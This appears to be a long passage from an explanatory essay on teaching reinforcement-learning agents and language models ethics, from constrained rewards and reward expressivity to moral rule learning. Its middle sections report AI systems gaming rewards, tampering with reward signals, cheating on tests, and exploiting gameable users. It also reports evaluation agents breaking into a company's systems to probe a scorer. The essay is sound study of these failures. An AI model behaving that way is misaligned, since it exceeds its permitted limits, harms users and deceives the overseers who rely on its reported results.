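One alternative is to apply the limit within each episode before taking the average. Suppose the 35 points count only if the episode contains no more than one violation, and each violation still costs 1. The first agent again scores 34. The second earns 35 in each of its nine clean episodes and −10 in the last, for an average of 30.5. Let G be the pair of totals for an episode (task reward and ethical penalty), and let u be the function that turns the pair into one number. Applying the limit after averaging gives u(E[G]), while applying it within each episode gives E[u(G)]. The two are always equal if u is a weighted sum, but they can differ here because the limit makes u non-linear.

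Weighted sums also cannot select some compromises. Suppose there are three available policies, which earn 10 for the task and 0 for ethics, 0 for the task and 10 for ethics, and 4 for each. A designer who thinks both totals should be at least 3 would choose the third, but no positive weight gives it the highest weighted sum. At w = 1, for instance, it scores 8 and the others score 10. Keeping the rewards separate, as multi-objective reinforcement learning does, lets the designer state the minimum directly.

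### Three dilemmas in a survival game

How much difference does this make to agents that learn imperfectly in a complicated world? Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, a preprint from August, compared four training methods in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights or avoids creatures. They wrote three dilemmas:

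- In No Killing, cows, bats and snails are easy food, but killing one is a violation. The agent can grow plants instead.
- In Sustainability, wood is useful, but each unit beyond eight in an episode is a violation.
- In Proportional Force, killing a hostile creature that was more than five squares away is a violation.

The first method took 10 points off for each violation, in some versions also ending the episode after one violation or after four. The second used a weighted sum, with five different weights. The third, a Lagrangian method, set a limit on the average number of violations per episode and adjusted the penalty automatically, raising it while the agent was over the limit and lowering it while the agent was under. The fourth applied a limit inside each episode, using a score close to

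u = g(v) × (game reward) − c × v

where v is the number of violations in the episode, c is a small charge for each, and g(v) is almost 1 within the limit and almost 0 beyond it. Since the best action now depends on how many violations the agent has already committed, the researchers added the running totals to what it could observe.

They did 183 training runs, with three random starting points, or seeds, for each setting. They then tested every agent in the same version of the game, where a detector counted violations without punishing them.

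On No Killing, an agent trained without an ethical penalty scored 37.1 and killed a harmless creature in 95 per cent of episodes. Training it to avoid almost all killing lowered its score by about 16 per cent, whichever of four methods the researchers used. When they plotted average score against average violations, the results for all four methods lay on the same curve.

The differences appeared in the worst episodes. Singh and colleagues picked agents with similar scores and looked at the tenth of episodes with the most killings:

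| Agent on No Killing | Average score | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes | Episodes with more than one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode limit of one | 34.2 | 1.04 | 0.4% |
| Lagrangian | 34.3 | 1.14 | 1.3% |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 2.20 | 13.8% |

The result for the weighted sum looks dramatic partly because that agent killed more overall. It scored a little higher than the other two agents but committed nearly twice as many violations per step. The Lagrangian agent is a fairer comparison, because its score and average rate of violations were almost the same as those of the per-episode agent. Compared with the Lagrangian agent, the per-episode limit had a real but small advantage.

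The difference between the two agents was much larger on Sustainability. At similar scores, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations for the per-episode agent and 3.73 for the Lagrangian agent. The per-episode agent committed more than one violation in 10 per cent of episodes, and the Lagrangian agent did so in 55 per cent. Singh and colleagues treat this as weaker evidence, because the agents had little incentive to use up their limit and one run collapsed. They also checked whether the per-episode agents did better only because they could see their running totals. Agents that had the same information but trained on a weighted sum did not improve in the same way.

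Proportional Force posed little dilemma because even the unconstrained agent almost never attacked a distant creature. The rule was also a crude version of proportionality, since it counted an attack on a distant archer as unprovoked even if the archer was shooting.

The researchers hand-coded all the ethics in the study. They decided what counted as a violation, how many violations to tolerate and how heavily to penalise each one. One group of agents trained on a scoring function fitted to comparisons between episodes, but those comparisons came from the researchers' own rule. On Proportional Force, where the episodes used for fitting never contained more than one violation, the fitted function sometimes ranked episodes with three violations above episodes with one. The study is good evidence about how to make an agent keep to a stated limit, but not about where that limit should come from.

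### Correcting an agent after training

Craftax has only a few kinds of wrongdoing, and a program can detect them from changes in the game. Lying and manipulation are harder to detect. MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023, consists of 134 text-based adventure games with more than 572,000 scenes. Labels mark actions that involve deception, killing, stealing and other harms. Agents choose from a list of actions and earn points for achieving the story's goals.

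In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained agents to earn as many points as possible in ten of these games. The agents averaged 29.7 points out of 100, compared with 12.0 for an agent that chose at random. They also committed 62 per cent more ethical violations than the random agent. The training did not reward wrongdoing itself, but wrongdoing often earns points in these stories.

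In November 2025, the researchers proposed a way to correct such agents without training them again. They trained a separate classifier, a model that assigns labels, to recognise each kind of harm in a scene and a possible action. When the agent plays, it chooses each action with a probability that mixes its own preferences with those of the classifier:

P(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

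Suppose the agent would kill a guard with probability 0.7 and sneak past him with probability 0.3, and the classifier assigns these actions probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. With α at 0.5, the probability of killing the guard falls to 0.4. The reward function and the values the agent learned from it do not change.

An older method, from the original benchmark, works during training. It lowers the estimated value of an action by a set amount whenever a classifier judges it harmful, which makes it a fixed penalty with a learned detector. The table compares the two methods, with the random agent's violations set at 100:

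| Agent | Points | Total violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Penalty during training | 27.7 | 106 |
| Corrected afterwards, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Corrected afterwards, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method gives better ethical behaviour than the penalty, but the improvement in total violations is slight. The penalty removed most of the excess wrongdoing and lowered the score by 2 points, while the later correction removed only a little more and lowered the score by 14. With α at 0.5, the corrected agent was about as unethical overall as one choosing at random, and scored less than 4 points more.

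The correction does better than the penalty against a particular kind of harm. With α at 1, it reduced killing from 162 to 50, while the penalty reduced it to 102. But preventing one harm can encourage another. Killing tended to go up when deception and spying went down, and vice versa, probably because the stories often offer a choice between violence and trickery. The method can also work in reverse. When the researchers used the classifiers to make agents trained with the penalty behave worse, deception and killing rose close to their original levels, while unfairness, trespassing and stealing rose only a little. They present this as useful when the original training had the wrong values, but it also lets anyone who controls α and the classifiers decide which ethics the agents follow.

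### Standards that no reward can express

All these methods assume that some reward function would produce the desired behaviour. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that this is sometimes false for Markov rewards, which do not depend on history. For some environments and sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward makes every acceptable policy better than every unacceptable one.

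Fair treatment gives a simple example, with the same structure as one of theirs. The household robot has found belongings of two guests and visits the first guest's room, then the second's. In each room it can return the item now (N) or keep it until morning (M). Either is fine, but the robot must treat both guests alike, so NN and MM are acceptable and NM and MN are not. Suppose the state records only which room the robot is in. The value V of each policy is then the reward for its action in the first room plus the discounted reward for its action in the second, and it follows that

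V(NN) + V(MM) = V(NM) + V(MN)

because both sides add up the same four rewards. If both fair policies were worth more than both unfair ones, the left side would have to be larger than the right. No choice of numbers can make it so.

The result also holds outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every environment there were some sets that no reward function could express. This happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also proved that a set of acceptable policies can be expressible in each of two environments while no single reward function expresses it in both, so a designer who does not know where the agent will work may be unable to write a suitable reward. However, they found an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none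 exists, provided the designer can list the acceptable policies and describe the environment.

One way around the theorem is to add information to the robot's state. If the state also records what the robot did in the first room, the designer can reward it for doing the same in the second. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that adding information to the state can resolve one of the original counterexamples. But it is hard to know what to add. Fairness between two guests requires one extra fact, while promises, debts and past injuries could require many. A learner also needs more experience as the number of possible histories grows.

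The other solution is to use more than one reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proved that a reward with several dimensions can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. In the example, ignoring the discount, one reward could be +1 for returning the first guest's item now and −1 for returning the second's, and another could be the reverse. The robot treats the guests alike exactly when neither total reward is below zero. A single reward on the same state could not express this requirement here, which is a stronger argument for keeping rewards separate than convenience.

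### Learning reasons from corrections

A more radical alternative is to take moral decisions out of the reward function. In the Saarland University master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) designed an agent that learns which facts are reasons for which obligations.

Her agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about, and some fall into the water and will drown unless the agent rescues them. The agent may also knock someone off the bridge by bumping into them. Following the philosopher John Horty's account of moral reasoning, the agent stores reasons as default rules, which hold unless something overrides them. One rule says that if there is a person in the water, the agent must rescue them. Another says that if there is a person on the bridge, the agent must not push them off. If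 the agent cannot meet both obligations, it follows a ranking of the rules.

The agent can learn these rules from a moral judge instead of starting with them. If it ignores a drowning person because it has no rule about drowning people, the judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds the rule. The judge can correct the agent's rankings in the same way. Separate components then carry out the obligations. One blocks actions that would break a prohibition, and another uses reinforcement learning to work out how to reach someone in the water.

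Rules have a clear advantage over a penalty because a designer can read them and see why the agent stopped. A rule about people in the water also applies wherever the agent recognises a person in the water. In the wallet example, a correction that mentioned ownership would immediately rule out "take brown leather things to the door", which five hundred rewards could not do.

But the judge then has to supply what the reward function used to supply. Dargasz suggests that the judge might be a group of people with a stake in the system, but in her experiments it was a program with its own rules. Her agent recovered those rules in small simulated worlds, which is much easier than learning from people who disagree or change their minds. The rules also leave out the consequences of actions and their probabilities, a limitation she discusses, so the agent can be just as obliged to attempt a rescue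 that will almost certainly fail as one that will almost certainly succeed. The agent also still needs a suitable reward to learn how to perform a rescue.

Even the simple example leaves room for moral disagreement. Dargasz considers an agent that has learned to rank rescue above not pushing, and so pushes one person off the bridge to reach another who is drowning. She thinks this reasoning is arguably sound. Most people condemn pushing a man off a footbridge to save five, so many would probably want a different judge.

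### Training stable habits

Ghasemi and Crowley, who also worked on the Craftax study, suggested another alternative in December 2025. Agents could acquire the stable dispositions they call virtues partly by watching others who behave well, even if imperfectly, and partly through an existing method called affinity-based reinforcement learning.

This method starts from a virtue prior, a policy that describes how a virtuous agent would tend to act. (This template for behaviour is not a prior in the Bayesian sense.) The agent then maximises

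J = E[reward] − λL

where L is the average squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and those in the template, and λ sets how much the difference matters. In an experiment based on *Papers, Please*, a video game about a border inspector, agents chose the honest action more often as λ rose, until they came close to the template.

Such a habit would weaken as the reward for dishonesty grew. Suppose the template is honest with probability 0.9, and dishonesty earns 1 point more than honesty. Setting the derivative of J to zero gives the agent's best probability of honesty as 0.9 − 1/(2λ), which is 0.8 when λ is 5. If the advantage of dishonesty rises to 5 points and the agent keeps learning, the probability falls to 0.4. A large enough reward for dishonesty would therefore overcome the agent's tendency towards honesty, much as it would overcome a fixed penalty. A larger λ raises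 the reward needed, but it also ties the agent more closely to a template that may be wrong, or may be no use for the task.

Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge many of these problems, including that the template is hard to write for complicated tasks, that results depend heavily on λ, and that the existing experiment was very simple and had a single agent. Their paper is a research plan with no experiments of its own. For cases where a virtue is not enough, they sketch a system in which fixed rules first block forbidden actions, and another component then chooses between a virtuous policy and one that aims at the best consequences. That component would have to learn when each is appropriate, which is itself a difficult moral question. They also ask whether any of these methods can avoid turning ethics back into a single reward. Affinity-based learning does not, because J is one number and the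 agent will give up some honesty whenever the reward for doing so is large enough.

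## Does a rewarded agent learn the rule or only how to earn the reward?

An agent receives reward only as a series of numbers, and agents can learn very different things from the same numbers. Suppose the household robot's designer rewards it for every minute in which its camera shows no dirt. The robot can earn the full reward by facing a wall. This is reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a mistake in the reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) recounts a similar case with a real robot, which was supposed to grasp an object but positioned itself between the object and the camera, so that the model judging its success wrongly counted this as a grasp.

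In goal misgeneralisation, the reward function is correct, but the agent learns to pursue something that happened to coincide with reward in training. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for each lost wallet it returns, but has only found wallets while the householder was in the room. It may learn to return property only when someone is watching. The robot earned every point by returning a wallet, as intended, so correcting the reward function would not help.

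In reward tampering, the agent takes over the process that produces the reward. If the robot's reward is a number in its memory, the robot could write a larger number there and leave the wallet under the sofa. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, because a reward function could in principle penalise the tampering if the state recorded its effects.

### When a proxy is safe to maximise

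Skalse and colleagues distinguish the true reward, which captures what the designer cares about, from the proxy, which the agent trains on. They call the pair hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's expected discounted reward. Switching from π′ to π then improves the proxy and makes things worse.

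In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1. The designer rewards it only for the attic:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |

The robot ranks these policies in the wrong order. This could not happen if the designer rewarded it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom. A policy with a higher proxy reward would then clean at least one more of those two rooms, and the other policy could at most make up the difference by cleaning the kitchen.

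Rough weights can also lead the robot to prefer the worse option. Suppose it earns 1 for each room it cleans, but the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3. It then prefers cleaning the attic and bedroom, truly worth 2.5 together, to cleaning only the kitchen, worth 3. If the kitchen were truly worth 2, the same reward would be safe.

Even the safe proxies fail once the robot can choose at random. Under the reward for the attic and bedroom, cleaning only the attic earns 1 and is truly worth 1. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the bedroom with probability 0.9 earns only 0.9 but is truly worth 1.9. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

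To see why, suppose the agent can choose at random between the best policy and the worst, and then stick to its choice. (If no policy is best by both rewards, the pair is already hackable.) Suppose also that some other policy earns as much proxy reward as choosing the best policy 70 per cent of the time, but only as much true reward as choosing it 40 per cent of the time. Choosing the best policy 55 per cent of the time then earns less proxy reward than this other policy but more true reward. Such reversals are avoided only if the two percentages match for every policy, in which case the two rewards rank all policies identically.

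Considering only policies that come close to the highest proxy reward doesn't help, because the same theorem applies to them. A finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, always has some useful unhackable proxies, but these proxies can be hard to find.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to reward a robot for a narrow task and rely on it to respect the designer's other values. The task reward is a proxy for the designer's broader values, and by this definition it will be hackable. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deploying it.

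They admit that the definition is very strict, though. A dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable because some conceivable policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but no robot is likely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. A hackable reward is also not always hacked. In experiments they cite, Pan and colleagues built flawed proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some of these cases, the true reward rose along with the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapsed, so early success is poor evidence that a proxy is safe.

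*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and adds a threshold. The proxy must first be a reasonable one, meaning that it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the one the agent followed before training. Hacking occurs if the best policy for the proxy does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes this as

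J_true(π*_proxy) < J_true(π_ref)

Suppose the cleaning robot used to clean each room two days in three, for an average true reward of 2 a day. If training on the attic reward leaves it cleaning only the attic, its true reward falls to 1 a day, which counts as hacking. If it used to clean each room only one day in six, the same policy would be an improvement. This definition is closer to what people usually mean by hacking, but applying it requires knowing the true reward, and in ethics people dispute what the true reward is.

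### A correct reward and the wrong goal

The standard example of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs through a level, avoids enemies and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin. The agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin. They had learned to reach the right-hand end, which in training earned the same reward as collecting the coin.

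A test score can make an agent look as if it has partly learned the rule when it may not have. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, so most of the coins the trained agent collected were probably just in its way. The researchers think the difference may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

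More varied training helps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result, then placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level. Agents trained this way learned to collect coins anywhere in a level. This small change worked because the researchers already knew which two things training had confused. The robot's designer would have to suspect that the householder's presence, the colour of the wallets, the room and the time of day mattered, and vary each of them.

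### Would a reward maximiser seize its reward?

Reward tampering is mostly a worry about more capable agents. Abel and colleagues discuss two versions of this worry. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a sufficiently intelligent agent maximising reward in the real world would cheat by modifying its reward signal to make a high reward trivial to get. Daniel Dewey argued in 2011 that such an agent maximises numbers, which is not how people treat their goals.

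*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the reward function is typically a program running on a nearby computer. An agent might alter the program, which is sometimes called wireheading, or influence the feedback that people use to update it. People can easily see that this would raise the reward, and nothing in principle prevents an advanced system designed to maximise reward from seeing it too. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) adds that an agent that found such an easy source of reward would not be inclined to stop using it.

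Abel and colleagues reply that the argument applies only to an agent that does not know its reward function and tries to maximise the reward events it observes. An agent that knows the function can use it to evaluate the outcomes it predicts, including those in which somebody has changed the function, so it has no incentive to tamper.

Let θₜ stand for the reward function in force at time t, and θ₀ for the original one. The two kinds of agent maximise different sums:

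Observed reward: E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ; θₜ) ]

Known reward function: E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ; θ₀) ]

Suppose the robot can spend one step altering its reward program so that it gives a reward of 100 on each of the next two steps. With γ at 0.9, an agent that maximises observed reward values the alteration at 90 + 81 = 171, against 8.1 for returning the wallet. An agent that uses the original function values the alteration at 0, because it returns no wallet and cleans no floor. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) proposes the same solution for agents that simulate the results of their policies, and notes that it is easiest to implement when the agent knows the function.

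The reply is sound for agents of this kind, and it shows that reinforcement learning need not lead to tampering. These agents are still not guaranteed to be safe, because a known reward function can be a bad one. The robot facing the wall could have perfect knowledge of a reward function that scored camera images instead of the room itself. In response to Dewey, Abel and colleagues agree that giving an agent the right goals is an open problem, but they do not think it is insurmountable.

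### Goals that nobody wrote in

Modern AI systems are mostly trained neural networks, and neither description fits them well. During training, a program outside the network calculates the reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make highly rewarded actions more likely. The network need not contain a copy of the reward function, so it may have nothing to evaluate predicted outcomes with. The reply by Abel and colleagues therefore gives no assurance about what the network will do.

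Bostrom's conclusion does not necessarily follow either. The CoinRun agents ran past coins that would have earned them reward, so they were not reward maximisers. They were pursuing something that had led to reward in the past. A more capable network might learn to pursue reward itself, the approval of whoever is watching, or the return of lost property, and all three goals could produce the same behaviour throughout training.

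The learning algorithm, however, does respond to observed rewards, which matters if an agent tampers while it is still learning. Suppose a Q-learning robot accidentally alters its reward program and immediately receives 100. If the old entry for that action was 0, the learning rate is 0.2 and the next state has no value yet, the entry rises to 20. That is well above the 8.1 for returning the wallet, so the robot will alter the program again. It can learn this without planning to cheat or knowing what a reward program is. But if the robot never tries the action, training does not directly reinforce it.

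The same is true of language models. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) found that a model which learns only from its own responses keeps some of the protection that its earlier safety training gave it, because it rarely produces the harmful responses that the reward would reinforce. Training on responses from other sources removed this protection. A network's initial habits can therefore matter as much as the reward, but they do not provide the kind of guarantee that Abel and colleagues described.

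### Moral rewards in simple games

Language models are useful for studying what an agent learns from a moral reward, because researchers can describe new situations to them. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model, on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. The opponent usually played tit-for-tat, copying the model's previous move.

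The prompt did not name the game, called the two moves "action1" and "action2", and asked the model to score as many points as possible. The researchers compared four rewards over 1,000 training episodes, with five random seeds:

- The selfish reward was the model's own points.
- The deontological reward was −3 for defecting against an opponent who had just cooperated, and otherwise 0.
- The utilitarian reward was both players' points added together.
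- The combined reward was the model's own points with the deontological penalty.

The selfish model learned to defect. The deontological model learned to almost never defect against a cooperator, and the utilitarian model learned to cooperate. With the combined reward, the model cooperated and defected about equally often, but still avoided defecting against a cooperator. Switching from the selfish reward to a moral one halfway through training undid much of the selfish behaviour.

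Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other two-player games, with new names for the moves and an opponent that chose at random. The deontological model still almost never defected against an opponent that had just cooperated, but it mostly defected against one that had just defected. This is decent evidence that it had learned a conditional rule, because a model with a general habit of cooperating would have mostly cooperated in both cases.

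The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time, even in a game where defecting would have produced a higher total. This may be because cooperating always added 2 points to the total in the training game, raising it from 4 to 6 if the opponent cooperated and from 2 to 4 if the opponent defected. Always cooperating therefore earned the same reward as maximising the total throughout training, just as reaching the end of the level earned the same reward as reaching the coin in CoinRun. Tennant and colleagues also suggest this explanation, but they consider that the model may instead have been unable to take its opponent's last move into account.

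The deontological score could not reveal the problem, because an agent that always cooperates never defects against a cooperator. The utilitarian model therefore scored about as well as the model trained on the deontological standard.

Other checks suggest that some of the learning was superficial. When the researchers kept the moves' original names but swapped their meanings, the model's behaviour changed. Models also tended to repeat their patterns from the prisoner's dilemma when a prompt used the same move names but contained no payoffs. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to show that a moral framework has generalised. The objection seems right for broad claims about morality, since all five games are small payoff tables with two moves per player.

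*Pedagogical Games*, presented at a 2026 conference, reports transfer to tasks much less like the training games. Models trained only on numerical games, without any moral language, took up to 35 per cent fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. But this happened only after training on repeated public goods games, in which several players decide how much to contribute to a common pot. Two-player reciprocity games, such as the one Tennant and colleagues used, did not have this effect. The difficulty of the games also had to suit the model's ability. The 35 per cent figure is the best case, and a model can take fewer harmful actions without having learned why they are harmful. Still, the result weakens the view that moral rewards merely teach models which token to print.

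### Does learned cheating spread?

Bad behaviour can also transfer between tasks. Anthropic published a study of this by MacDiarmid and colleagues in November 2025. As Eshuijs and colleagues summarise it, learning to hack rewards in production training environments made models behave worse on safety evaluations and realistic agentic tasks. Several measures reduced the problem, including more varied safety training and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt requests or permits the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general trait.

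Eshuijs and colleagues object that the study used closed models and reported few details of their training, so other researchers cannot easily reproduce it or tell whether it applies to other models. Jose and Stastny reported in 2026 that training a model on documents which presented reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent wider misbehaviour once the model had learned to hack. This suggests that calling a hack acceptable is not always enough, but it does not refute the case for inoculation prompting, because reading documents is different from receiving a prompt during the hacking.

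Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), who report that finding in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, also tested whether a learned rule against cheating survives training that rewards cheating. They taught an open model, gpt-oss-20b, a constitution of five rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. They trained it first on documents about the rules, then on examples of answers that followed them, and then by reinforcement learning, with another model judging whether its answers complied. Finally, they trained the model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating.

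The programming problems used to measure cheating had tests that contradicted the instructions, so an honest solution always failed. On one set, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent after it trained on the hackable tasks. Models that had learned the constitution also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following it during this training did not reduce the cheating.

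Khursheed and colleagues also gave the models short writing tasks with an obvious loophole, such as a thank-you note scored by how often it contained words like "grateful". After the same hackable training, the models trained on the constitution still cheated less on these tasks than the original model did. The rule had weakened where the reward opposed it, but it lasted better on tasks unlike the ones in training.

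Even before that training, the constitution's effect varied by task. The models cheated less on the writing tasks, but on one of the two sets of programming problems they cheated about as often as the original model. Giving a reason for the constitution's rules also made little difference, though the only substantive reason tested was an odd one that derived honesty and the avoidance of harm from American interests.

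A reward can also teach a model which users to treat badly. Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 open models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) as chatbots and rewarded them for satisfying simulated users. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning harmful short-term advice would please them. When an aspiring fashion model asks about taking up smoking to stay thin, one chatbot replies, "Go for it!" A cautious new parent who asks about smoking and stress gets sensible advice. Anyone who tested the chatbot only on cautious users would conclude that it had learned to give good advice.

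Larger models were safer in some environments and more harmful in others. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than other users, and correlated this gap with model size. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.84 when the chatbot acted as a therapist, +0.81 when a general chatbot gave advice, and +0.72 when the conversation was about politics. Further experiments traced the reversal to features of the environments, including the chatbot's role and whether the prompt described the user's weaknesses or left the model to infer them. Most existing safety tests did not predict which models would exploit people. Another language model simulated the users, so the effect sizes may not carry over to real conversations, but the reversal is a good reason not to generalise from one training environment.

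The same caution applies to real incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not at stealing the answers. An agent that had learned to pursue scores might behave this way, but the investigation does not isolate training rewards as the cause. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, though it considered them often unreliable. The agents' circumstances may also explain the behaviour, since many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and those that found one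 another began to receive requests and assignments from the group.

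## Can moral rules be inferred from a few examples?

An agent that learns only from reward can acquire any goal that happened to earn reward in training. Children usually have more evidence, because adults also tell them which acts break a rule. In *Rational Rules* (2021), the philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that children infer moral rules from this evidence by ordinary statistical reasoning. He thinks model-free learning alone can't explain moral judgement. In *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023), Joshua May reports Nichols's remark that only a sadistic parent would teach a child a rule by reinforcement instead of simply stating it.

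Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) note in *Rational learners and parochial norms* that young children rarely hear a moral rule spelled out, and that most of the instruction they do get is some form of "no!" or "don't!" Yet children as young as three have a subtle understanding of rules.

Suppose a nursery teacher says "that's against the rules" when one child hits another, when a second child bites and when a third pushes. A child watching could conclude that she must not hurt anyone. She could also conclude that she must not let anyone get hurt, which would forbid her to stand by while others fight. All three examples fit both rules, and the teacher never said that standing by is fine. People nonetheless tend to read such rules narrowly, as prohibitions on causing an outcome but not on allowing it.

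Some psychologists attribute this to emotion. Other researchers, such as the legal scholar John Mikhail, attribute it to an innate moral grammar like the innate grammar Noam Chomsky proposed for language. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) offered a third explanation, that the evidence supports the narrow reading.

### Why narrow rules fit better

Their argument depends on where the examples come from. Suppose the teacher picks them at random from the kinds of conduct that the rule forbids. If a rule h covers |h| kinds of case, each kind has a probability of 1/|h| of being the example. The probability of n independent examples that all fit the rule is therefore

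P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

The narrow rule covers 4 kinds of case, which are hitting, biting, pushing and kicking. The broad rule also covers standing by during each of these, which makes 8. The three examples have a probability of (1/4)³ = 1/64 under the narrow rule and (1/8)³ = 1/512 under the broad one, so they favour the narrow rule by 8 to 1. If the child thought the two rules equally likely beforehand, the posterior for the narrow rule is 8/9, or about 0.89. Each further example of hurting doubles the odds in favour of the narrow rule. A single rebuke for standing by would eliminate the narrow rule, because such an example has a probability of zero under that rule.

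This is the size principle, which says that each example adds the most support to the smallest hypothesis that fits all the examples. If the teacher did forbid standing by, it would be a strange coincidence that she never mentioned it. May illustrates the principle with a friend who owns dice with 6 to 10 sides, rolls one of them twelve times and always gets less than 6. Any of the dice could have produced exactly those rolls, but the six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to have done so as the ten-sided one.

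Nichols applies the same reasoning to intended and foreseen harm. The harms that people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee, so a child who hears only intended harms condemned should infer a rule against intended harm. This would explain the trolley judgements without supposing that intended harm has been punished more. But the explanation works only if children hear few complaints about side effects, and the child Ayars imagined, scolded for toppling a shelf of toys while grabbing one, has heard such a complaint. May similarly notes that many of adults' everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. The size principle allows for broader rules that cover these wrongs if people receive examples of them, but a full theory would also have to explain how people learn those rules.

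### Teaching people invented rules

Nichols and colleagues gave people examples of violations and asked which other cases broke the same rule. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about their paper, reports that participants who saw examples of someone causing an outcome extended the rule to other acts and outcomes, but not to someone who failed to prevent the outcome. To teach them that the rule covered omissions, the researchers had to include omissions among the examples.

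The size principle predicts this, but so does an innate preference for narrow rules, so a stronger test changes how many cases each rule covers while keeping the number of examples the same. Partington and colleagues ran such a test. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants from two imaginary groups, Hibbles and Glerks. About 35 per cent of each group wore a ribbon. A video then picked out four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, and labelled each "This is against the rule." Participants judged whether the rule applied to other islanders and to a visitor.

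If the four came from a group that made up 20 per cent of the island, 7 of the 35 ribbon-wearers belonged to it. A rule for that group alone covers only a fifth as many ribbon-wearers as a rule for everyone, so four examples favour it by 5⁴, or 625 to 1. If the group made up 80 per cent of the island, the same calculation gives only about 2.4 to 1. Participants' answers moved in the predicted direction. They applied the rule only to the group in the video in 54 per cent of usable trials when that group was the minority, 45 per cent when the groups were equal and 43 per cent when it was the majority.

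The change is much smaller than the calculation implies. Partington and colleagues conclude that people may have a bias towards inclusive rules, whereas many psychologists believe that people have a tribal bias in the other direction. However, no single bias of this kind fits both ends of the range. A prior strong enough to bring 625 to 1 down to 54 per cent would bring 2.4 to 1 down to less than 1 per cent, but the figure was 43 per cent. Participants may have differed in their priors, or may not have treated the four islanders as independent examples. The study is good evidence that people notice how large a group the examples come from, but not that they weigh this as Bayes' rule requires.

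The researchers also tested 120 children. Those aged seven and eight used the group sizes, while those aged five and six mostly applied the rule to everyone, whatever the group sizes. Other experiments have found that children of three or four consider how someone picked examples when judging what that person likes, so the younger children may have had trouble with this particular task. Still, subtle moral distinctions seem to appear several years before this kind of inference does, which is awkward for the theory.

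### Learning what rules are usually like

Nichols and colleagues also found that participants inferred a narrow rule from just one example of someone intentionally causing an outcome. One example favours a rule covering 4 cases over a rule covering 8 by only 2 to 1, so something else must have favoured the narrow rule from the start.

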